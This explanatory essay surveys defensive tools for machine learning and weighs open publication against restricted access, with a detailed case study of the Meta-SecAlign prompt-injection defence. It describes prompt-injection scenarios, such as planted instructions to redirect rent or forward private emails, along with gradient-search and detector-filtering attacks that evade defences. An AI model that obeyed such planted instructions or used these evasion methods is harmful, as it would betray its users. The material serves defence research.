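# Who can use defensive tools for machine learning, and how publication and access decisions affect it

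## Defensive tools for machine learning and what it takes to use them

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Banks use it to score loan applications, mail providers to sort out spam and police forces to match faces, and several companies sell chatbots built with it. People who would gain from a wrong answer try to cause one, and have done so for about as long as spam filters have existed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when studies showed that a few careful edits could get a junk message past a filter and still leave it readable. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and added words common in legitimate mail.

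An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have built tools to defend against adversarial examples and several other kinds of misuse. Some protect the deployer, the organisation that runs a machine learning system. Others protect subjects, the people about whom such a system makes decisions or collects data, often without their consent.

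### Five families of tool

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. The maker of a spam filter might misspell the training messages as a spammer would, and keep the label "spam" on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method a precise objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

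In the formula, x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For photographs, S often contains every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. W is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. E averages W over examples drawn from the data distribution D, and the minimum on the left means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

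In practice a program can only approximate W. It nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back inside S if it has left, and repeats. Training then adjusts θ on the attacked picture instead of the clean one, which takes more computing than ordinary training. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs in ten classes still got only 46% of them right under their strongest attacks, though the figure for handwritten digits was above 89%. Even a low loss guarantees nothing about changes outside S. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues write in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* that nobody knows every future attack, so developers have to pick representative ones and ideally retrain as new ones appear.

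AI agents, which are language models that read files and web pages and take actions for a user, have a different weakness. They may follow instructions planted in the text they read, which are called prompt injections. For example, if a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment, anyone who can write in that notice can add a line telling the agent to send the money elsewhere. Some defences filter what the model reads or restrict what it may do. Model-level defences train the model itself to disregard planted instructions.

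*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained to ignore instructions planted in outside text. The agent's developer puts trusted instructions and outside text into separately labelled slots. The researchers trained the model on ordinary tasks with unrelated questions planted in the outside text. In one example, the task was to give an omelette recipe, the planted question was about the origins of yoga, and the model was trained to prefer the recipe to an answer about yoga. The researchers put the planted question sometimes before the rest of the outside text and sometimes after it, because a model trained only with the question at the end learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's real request. On one set of agent tests, the share of successful injections fell from 53.8% to 0.5%.

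A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. The site's developers write a policy in plain language, and the classifier takes the policy and a post as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a check that needs very little compute, because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. Suspicious exchanges then go to a classifier that needs more compute. On real traffic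 the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Deployers have many classifiers to choose from. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers 18, from makers including Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator places in a picture, recording or text while making it. A detector is a program that reads the signal, usually with a secret key. Someone who receives a photograph of a flood can upload it to Google's detector for SynthID, Google's watermark. If the mark is there, an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the picture. The user learns little if the mark is absent. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that heavy editing may have degraded the signal, or the picture may come from a generator outside the four companies whose marks the site recognises (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao).

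Protective perturbations are small changes that people make to their own images or data so that models learn or recognise them badly. A photographer at a demonstration may want to publish the pictures without helping anyone identify the demonstrators. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) mentions EqualAIs, a project whose software alters a photograph so that programs are less likely to detect a face in it. An artist might alter digital copies of paintings to keep a model from learning the style.

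### Attackers and defenders

The photographer's altered picture is an adversarial example, the kind of input that adversarial training teaches a model to resist. "Attacker" and "defender" are therefore roles, and one person can hold both. A protester who hides from face recognition is an attacker to the system's operator and a defender to herself. Albert and colleagues observe that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In their similar example from lending, an outsider who reconstructs a credit model through repeated queries may be stealing it or checking whether race or gender affects its decisions. Both would use the same technique, so a defence that stops the thief also stops the auditor. "Access for defenders" is therefore meaningful only if someone specifies whose system, or whose face, the tool is supposed to protect.

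### What a user may need

The idea behind most of these tools is public. A competent team can use it to write the code and, with data and enough computing power, train its own weights (the model's parameters). Few users can do this, so most need somebody else's code or, better still, a finished model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chen and colleagues released their code and two defended models under licences that permit commercial use. They note that the comparable defences from industry are available only through closed interfaces.

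Open weights do not help every user. A business that rents a language model over the internet cannot retrain it, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) rules out one training-based defence for that reason, since the defence requires fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and access to the model's internals. Such a business depends on its supplier for this kind of defence, even if it can read the research and download the code.

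To check for a watermark, a user needs either the secret key or permission to query a detector that someone else runs.

Defences also differ in their running costs. A model-level defence like that of Chen and colleagues adds none after training, but a classifier has to process each new message. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use in practice, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing in some of its launches. Skilled staff may be harder to find than computers. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer system before the company published its results. A small firm can download a classifier in an afternoon, but it probably could not match that amount of testing.

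A person with the skill and equipment to test somebody else's system may still lack legal permission, because the terms of use or computer misuse law forbid it. According to Rijo, the terms of Google's detector ban bulk checking by software, so a researcher who wanted to measure the detector's error rate over ten thousand files would presumably need Google's consent.

Because these needs are separate, a tool can be open in one respect and closed in another. Anthropic published the method behind its constitutional classifiers but not the weights. The method is to write down in plain language what is allowed and what is forbidden, have a language model generate examples from those rules, and train a classifier on the examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, applies the same method in two small classifiers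 with open weights. The published method was therefore enough for outsiders to build on, but HaloGuard is narrower, since it screens only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's system also monitors the model's reply. HaloGuard's developers compared it with other open classifiers but not with Anthropic's, so the scores don't show how much of the original's strength it recovers.

Access to SynthID has depended on whether people want to mark content or check it for marks. In May 2025, Google's announcement *SynthID Detector* said that its text watermarking was already open source, so any developer could mark text. Only admitted testers could use Google's portal to check for marks, and journalists and researchers who wanted access had to join a waitlist. In October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a standalone platform for checking in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*,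 and Google now admits anyone who signs in, subject to daily limits. *SynthID-Image* (2025) shows that companies can choose how to divide access, because the encoder that writes the mark and the decoder that reads it are separate components. A company can keep either one internal, or keep the encoder and let trusted partners or the public use the detector.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the adaptive attack

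A company that withholds weights or a decoder relies on secrecy to hinder attackers. Cryptographers have distrusted this approach since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn anew for every input meets both conditions. A fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, since an attacker can find the secret by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Trained weights seem a poor choice of secret because replacing them means training again.

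The principle also determines how to test a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works, and within the threat model (the stated limits on what the attacker may know and do). Older attacks are a weak test because their designers had other defences in mind. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking. Many attack programs follow the gradient, the slope that shows which small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences distort that slope, so the standard programs fail. The inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them another way, for instance by querying the model and studying its answers.

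Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds of test can give very different results. On one benchmark, injections made with a fixed set of techniques succeeded 0.5% of the time against their larger defended model, while a search that used the model's own gradients succeeded 47.1% of the time. That is still much better than the 98.1% for the undefended model, but they say that prompt injection is not solved. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

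An attacker can adapt to a defense without full knowledge of the system. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers with perfect knowledge from those with limited or almost no knowledge, and point out that the latter can train a substitute model on similar data and test attacks on it. Adapting is even easier with language models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) adopts a test method in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt, which requires only the ability to send prompts. Defenders therefore need to test against adaptive attacks even if they keep the model's weights closed.

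In the table below, the defender is whoever the tool protects. For protective perturbations, that is the person who alters the image.

| Family | What a defender needs | What an attacker could learn from seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training data, control of the model, extra computing power, staff to choose the attacks | Which changes the training left out; with the weights, a copy to rehearse on |
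| Model-level defence against prompt injection | A model open to fine-tuning, or a defended model to download | How the model separates instructions from outside text; with the weights, gradients for a tailored search |
| Safeguard classifier | Weights or a hosted service, a written policy, computing power for each message | Where the line between allowed and blocked runs; with the weights, unlimited private attempts |
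| Watermark and detector | The key, or permission to query the detector | Whether an edit has removed the mark; with the key, possibly how to forge it |
| Protective perturbation | The software, and the image before it goes online | The pattern of the changes, which a model's builder can train against |

People disagree about how much the right-hand column should count. Advocates of open publication hold that defences improve, and reach the people who need them, only if anyone can inspect and reuse them. More cautious people would weigh how much each publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Supporters of differential access want to shape access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They would start with vetted access, which admits only users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Some critics ask whom the defence serves, since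 it may protect an organisation that its own subjects have reason to fear.

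## The case for publishing defences openly

Researchers who favour open publication usually begin by doubting that secrets last. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace this doubt to computer security and describe how some AI researchers used it to justify releasing text generators that could write fake news. Those researchers reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own generators, and that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it. The argument looks easier to make for a defence than for a tool that can be used to attack, because publishing a defence also gives protection to people who have none.

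Publication also lets outsiders test a defence. When Chen and colleagues released Meta-SecAlign, the defended model described above, OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist prompt injection. Chen's team complained that outsiders could not get the code and data to reproduce OpenAI's method for a fair comparison. Outsiders also could not get either model's weights, which they would need for gradient-based attacks. Academics had published their own defences, but had tried them mainly on models with about 8 billion parameters. A weakness in a large commercial model could therefore stay hidden from everyone except the company and whoever exploited it. In *Keeping Network Outages Secret*, the security writer Bruce Schneier makes a commercial version of this argument, that people are safer when they have the information they need to put market pressure on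 vendors.

Publishing a defence also lets it protect people who don't use its owner's model. A hospital might run an open model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and a defence that exists only inside a closed model does nothing for that hospital. The owner may also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with safety. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 article in which the legal scholar Peter Swire argues that an organisation decides what to disclose on two largely independent grounds, the effect on security and the effect on its position in the market. So a company's decision to withhold a defence is weak evidence that withholding it makes anyone safer.

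### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire, who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, published an article in 2004 about two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while the American military taught in the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire reconciled them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

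| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure clearly improves security in the open-source case and harms it in the military case. Its effect is harder to judge in the information-sharing case. For example, defenders need warnings about unfixed flaws, but attackers can use them too.

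Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, illustrates when hiding a defence helps with the example of a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives and tells friends where it is, they will all walk around it. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers come only once, learn nothing from the attempt and cannot share information with one another. Swire combines these three conditions into one, the extent to which each attack is a first attack.

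A minefield comes close to this ideal. Each mine surprises the attacker, and moving the mines between attacks makes old maps useless. The defending army also has little to gain from publishing the mines' positions because it has little to learn from outsiders, as Shevlane and Dafoe put it in their summary of Swire.

Packaged software fails all three conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which trigger a trap that permanently freezes the program. A hacker with one copy would probably fail, but a hacker with many copies can ruin eleven, get in with the twelfth and post the route online. Software also gains more from openness than a minefield does, since outsiders find flaws that its makers can then repair. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install patches automatically. Keeping the repair secret would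 hardly work anyway because, as Swire points out, a company with millions of users cannot tell all of them about a flaw without also telling the attackers. More generally, according to the 2004 article, disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to install a defence.

Prompt injection looks more like the software case. An attacker can easily send an agent many emails, see which ones work and share the wording. Swire's draft includes an exception that may matter here. An attacker learns little about a hidden camera from repeated attacks because, unlike a pit, it can work without the attacker noticing. By the same logic, a deployer could publish its model-level defence and still have good reason to keep its methods of monitoring for abuse secret. Much of the case against publication depends on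 a separate dispute about whether anyone can patch a model as quickly as a program.

Some of the people Swire was writing about thought he had exaggerated the contrast. Swire (2004), in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, answered critics on a mailing list for security researchers. One of them, Barry Fitzgerald, had objected that advocates of free software demand disclosure only for programs that someone distributes to them, and do not object to a company or an army keeping its own systems private. The objection does little to weaken Swire's model, but it narrows the claim that open-source practice supports. On Fitzgerald's account, that practice supports publishing the defences of a model that people download, but gives much less support for publishing those of a classifier that runs only on a company's own servers.

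Some evidence on disclosure comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets. In a summary for an LSE blog, the researchers add that the attacks also ended sooner and that the total number was about the same. They think the earlier end shows that defenders installed countermeasures faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. These findings fit Swire's picture of a disclosure that helps both attackers and defenders, but they don't support the stronger claim that openness does no harm. The earlier end also depends on a countermeasure being available.

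### Meta-SecAlign

Meta-SecAlign is a useful test of the case for open publication because Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published nearly everything about it: the recipe, training code, weights and unfavourable results.

The recipe starts with a separate slot for outside text. Meta's Llama models already had labels for text from the system's developer, the user and the model itself, and Chen and colleagues added a fourth, "input". Developers change one line of code to use it. Their software also has to keep the labels' special markers out of the outside text, because an attacker could otherwise write a fake label and pose as the user.

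The simulated injections were drawn at random from the same public collection of instructions as the real tasks, and a coin toss decided where each one went. This gave 19,157 training examples, none of which contained an openly malicious instruction.

Each example needs a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the undefended model wrote both. The preferred answer was its response to the real task without the injection, and the rejected answer was its response to the planted instruction. The team's earlier method had used the collection's ready-made answers as the preferred ones, but Chen and colleagues found that the model's own answers better preserved its abilities and style. No human has to judge the answers, because the rule about whom to obey determines which one is right.

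The rejected answer is there because of a failure in an older defence, StruQ. StruQ trained a model only to make the right answer more likely. In a classifier with two labels, raising one lowers the other, but a language model has countless possible answers, and making one more likely may barely affect a particular wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, found that an attack which optimised its wording beat StruQ more than half the time. They proposed training on pairs instead. Direct preference optimisation, the method that both SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign use, minimises

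$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big),\quad\text{where}\quad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the whole input, including the injection, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model assigns to it, so r(y) is above zero if training has made the answer y more likely. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 here. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected one.

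Training keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction, so the model runs on W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are small matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Chen and colleagues trained with α at 8. Users can balance security against usefulness without further training by lowering α towards 0, which restores the undefended model. The 70-billion-parameter version took seven hours to train on eight high-end graphics processors. This training is cheap for a company or a well-funded laboratory, but running the finished model still takes four such processors.

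The table compares three versions of Llama-3.3-70B. "SecAlign" is the same model trained with the team's earlier recipe.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| SEP: attacks that succeed | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| WASP: web tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
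| AlpacaFarm: gradient search succeeds | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, on 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. An attack counts as successful if the agent makes the call the attacker wanted. SEP has about 9,100 ordinary instructions, each with its own injection. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of planting each injection and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, which helps explain why the undefended model fails almost every time. Across eight benchmarks of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points, on WASP's web tasks.

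In the AgentDojo tests, all three versions used a simple trick that repeats the user's request after the outside text, so 14.7% already describes a partly protected model. The jump in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, which often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call before the training. Chen and colleagues do not know why the training helped. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, the same recipe lowered usefulness by about two points and cut successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.2%.

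SecAlign's zero in the first row is the best argument in the table for open testing. SecAlign beats its successor on attack success alone, but it completed only 6.2% of its tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Chen and colleagues say that nobody had previously recognised this flaw. They found it by running a published recipe on a larger model and a published test. The two teams overlap heavily, so researchers were correcting their own earlier work in public, but outsiders could have done the same. They could not have done so if the defence had been closed.

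In July 2025 the team offered the models for non-commercial research only. On the larger model's download page, *Meta-SecAlign-70B*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues now describe it as ready for commercial use under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence. That permission covers the weights, but according to the project's notes, most of the code is under CC-BY-NC, which excludes commercial use. A firm may therefore build a product on the defended model but may not freely use the training code to defend a different one. Anyone who wants the weights must also fill in a form with their full legal name, date of birth and organisation.

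Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their defence. The training does nothing against a malicious user, because it teaches the model to obey the user. It does not help an agent that has to work out which text to trust. They have not tested injections that build on one another over several messages, and an attack through images has already succeeded against the Qwen version. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only as reference points, since a commercial service may contain other defences that outsiders cannot see. Both did well on AgentDojo, at 0.2% and 2.3%, but badly on SEP, at 52.6% and 74.6%.

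### Other open releases

Most open defences are less ambitious than a retrained model. In April 2025, Meta published LlamaFirewall, a free set of guards that developers can put around any language model. The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025) lists its parts. PromptGuard 2 detects injections and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) as they arrive. Another component checks the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal, and CodeShield checks the code an agent writes for dangerous constructions. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Sahana Chennabasappa, one of the developers, says that openness lets other people add their own detectors and rules.

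These guards can help users whom Meta-SecAlign cannot. A business that rents its model can still run PromptGuard 2 on text before sending it to the model, or use one of the open classifiers described earlier, such as HaloGuard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The limits are public too. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives the detector's window as 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Developers need this information, though it would presumably also be useful to an attacker who wanted to spread an instruction over two segments.

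Open tests matter as much as open defences. AgentDojo's code is free for any use, and the benchmark has a public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues put the full logs of their Llama runs in the AgentDojo repository so that others can look for the cause of the odd jump in completed tasks. A public leaderboard lets people compare defences, which they could not do with the closed ones. However, it also ranks defences higher for doing well against the particular attacks in the benchmark. The AgentDojo figures above come from one fixed style of attack, the most effective one the benchmark supplies.

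It is hard to find out who uses openly published defences. The page for *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, the smaller of Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues' Meta-SecAlign models, showed 1,048 downloads in a month and listed no company that hosted the model as a service. The download count does not show whether a student was experimenting with the model or a bank was deploying it, and without a host, anyone who wants the protection has to run the model themselves. Publication plausibly spreads protection to people outside the large companies, but these numbers are weak evidence that it does.

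Google has taken a middle course by publishing what it learned from defending Gemini, though Gemini itself stays closed. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, start from a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends an email with a planted instruction to forward the others. The attacker's problem is to find the text

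$$x_{adv}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A\big(M(x_{user},d_{priv},x_{adv}),\,d_{priv}\big)\big]$$

where M is the model, x_user the user's request, d_priv the private data and x_adv the planted text. A equals 1 if the model's output contains a working command that sends the private data out, and 0 if it does not. E averages over requests and data that the attacker cannot see. In practice the attacker invents some conversations, tunes the text on them and hopes that it carries over. Google's team automated this search and runs it continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

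Anyone who builds agents can use the resulting lessons without access to Gemini. A model that is better at following instructions is sometimes easier to attack. Defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks often failed after small changes to the attack. Training on attacks made Gemini harder to fool with no noticeable loss in its other abilities, contrary to a common belief among researchers. Shi and colleagues still do not think training alone can ever be enough, and they want further defences at every layer of the system. Outsiders cannot check the result with the gradient attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on their own model.

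### Rehearsal

Those gradient attacks are also the main reason to hesitate about open publication. An attacker with the weights on a private computer can practise for as long as they like. The search that broke Meta-SecAlign in 47.1% of cases could score up to 256,000 candidate wordings for each case. Trying that many on a live service would be slow and expensive, and somebody might notice. On a private computer, it takes only computing time, and the victim sees only the wording that worked.

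Under Swire's framework, publishing the recipe and publishing the weights fall into different categories. An attacker gains little from the recipe beyond knowing that the model has learned to ignore planted instructions. The weights help both attackers and defenders a great deal, so publishing them falls under information sharing, a category for which the framework has no general rule on whether to publish.

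Chen and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to the weights as "unrealistically strong". That is fair for a closed model, but less reassuring for a firm that deploys Meta-SecAlign itself, because its attackers can download the same weights. They would still have to find out that the firm uses the model. Each attack in the test was also tuned to one known task, whereas a real attacker often has to guess what the user will ask.

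Advocates of openness answer that defenders need the same access as attackers to find failures before someone exploits them. The history of this one line of work partly supports them. Gradient attacks exposed weaknesses in StruQ, which led to SecAlign. The SecAlign team reported that optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, but a later test on a larger model produced the 53.8% in the table. Closing the weights also doesn't remove the danger entirely. Shi and colleagues assume that some attackers can estimate the numbers they need from a closed model's outputs.

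Finding a failure is easier than repairing it, though. Between SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, the gradient search's success rate on the 70B model fell by less than seven points, and other researchers have since beaten the newer model with attacks that use search or reinforcement learning. Deployers who download the 70B model without reading the paper would also miss the most important finding from open testing, because the download page lists a success rate of 0.5% for attacks it labels "adaptive", while the paper reports 47.1% for the gradient search on the same benchmark.

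## The case that publication can help attackers more

Swire's four cases are useful once somebody has judged how much attackers and defenders each gain from a publication, but that is hard to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe tried to make it easier by splitting both gains into parts to consider separately. They had in mind research that people might misuse, such as text generators that can write fake news, so their reasoning needs some adjustment for defensive tools.

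### What each side gains

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude a further argument that researchers sometimes make, that their own paper hardly matters because another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasoned this way, every group would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

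Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow and understand research, how much money and further know-how they would need, and transferability, which is how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. For example, people may learn how to avoid a detector by studying its design. Transferability probably matters most for a defensive tool, because an attacker has little use for a spam filter except to learn how to get past it.

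The same questions apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about a danger they already know or a remedy they cannot apply. Shevlane and Dafoe add three considerations for defenders only: how many more people will look for a solution after the publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Their example is a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks in each building. The researcher came from computer security, where people expect disclosure, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

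The framework covers only security. Open research also contributes to economic growth and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such benefits can justify publishing research that helps attackers more than defenders.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. A state intelligence service may be able to reproduce a result without help, and a beginner may be unable to use it even with instructions. The zone includes very capable attackers if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, and it includes beginners if using the result takes almost no skill, as with a ready-made program that exploits a software flaw.

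Papers, code and weights help different attackers. A paper with a strong new idea is most useful to capable attackers who had nearly reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less capable attackers, since experts could write it from the paper. Weights are most useful to attackers who cannot afford to train the model.

That account of weights applies better to a text generator than to a defence. A criminal group with some money could follow the Meta-SecAlign recipe and train its own defended model in a few hours, but that model would only be similar to the one its victim runs, so an attack tuned on it might fail against the victim. With the published weights, the group can tune its attack on the same model the victim runs. Publication can therefore help even attackers who could easily pay for the training.

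A hospital that could never train a defended model may well be able to run one. Releasing weights to everyone therefore helps less wealthy defenders, but it also helps less wealthy attackers, so supporters of differential access want to check who receives the weights.

### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent English, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the versions one at a time over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and studied the risks between releases. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from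 computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that researchers often withhold details of a software flaw for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later in 2019 his own team released CTRL, a generator of similar size whose style and content users could control. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* acknowledges that people might misuse CTRL, and argues that researchers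 need access to such tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security. Socher therefore favoured release both when he thought the models harmless and when he thought them dangerous. His later argument may still be right, but only if defenders gain more from access than attackers do.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington argued for openness in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They built Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from details such as a headline and a date. People rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewrites of it 2.42. When the researchers adapted the same model to tell human articles from machine-written ones, it was right 92% of the time on Grover's articles, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models. They concluded that if developers kept generators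 private, defenders would have little protection against people who built their own.

In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. He argued that the danger was still limited, because long articles were easy to detect and propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. He also argued that anyone serious could build a similar model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and defences properly. The team first gave the largest version only to research groups that applied, more than 30 of them, and released it to everyone a few months later. Zellers was uneasy about the screening, which took time and followed rules the team had made up by itself.

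Two of these reasons conflict. Zellers expected a serious adversary to train a larger model than Grover, but Grover's detector did much worse against a generator larger than itself. On articles by the largest version of Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters, a detector of the same size was right 91.6% of the time. Detectors with 355 million and 124 million parameters were right 79.5% and 71.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures support giving defenders the largest model available, but they give little reason to expect the released detector to stop the adversary Zellers feared most.

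People had defended the release of GPT-2 by saying that its output was hard to control, but within months Grover and CTRL let users control the text with a headline or a label. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge a line of research by what it is likely to produce, rather than by the weaknesses of one model.

They also report a finding by Grover's own developers that counts against releasing the detector. An attacker can generate many articles, run them through the detector and keep those it classifies as human-written. When the developers filtered Grover's output this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had first been trained on many of them. The danger may be greater for short posts than for full articles, because Zellers and colleagues found that a filtering method of this kind did not work well on texts of several hundred words. People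 who want to remove a watermark could use a public watermark detector in the same way.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2 itself. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into people with few skills, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. The company monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage and which had died down by May, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. This is mildly reassuring about the moderately skilled group, which probably overlaps most with the Goldilocks zone. It is weak evidence about states, whose work OpenAI could not observe, and nine months is a short time to look.

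### Is AI less like software than researchers assumed?

Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides of this debate relied too much on the comparison with software flaws. Software flaws are unusually easy to defend against because a patch removes them completely, and disclosing one gives attackers relatively little because they would often have found it anyway.

Misuse of AI often exploits a weakness that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People usefully take a familiar voice as proof of identity, and training everyone to distrust familiar voices would burden honest callers too. A program that detected artificial voices might have to listen in on calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defender is often a company such as Facebook, which employs enough AI researchers to discover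 a defence without help, while many attackers have no such staff. The two tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

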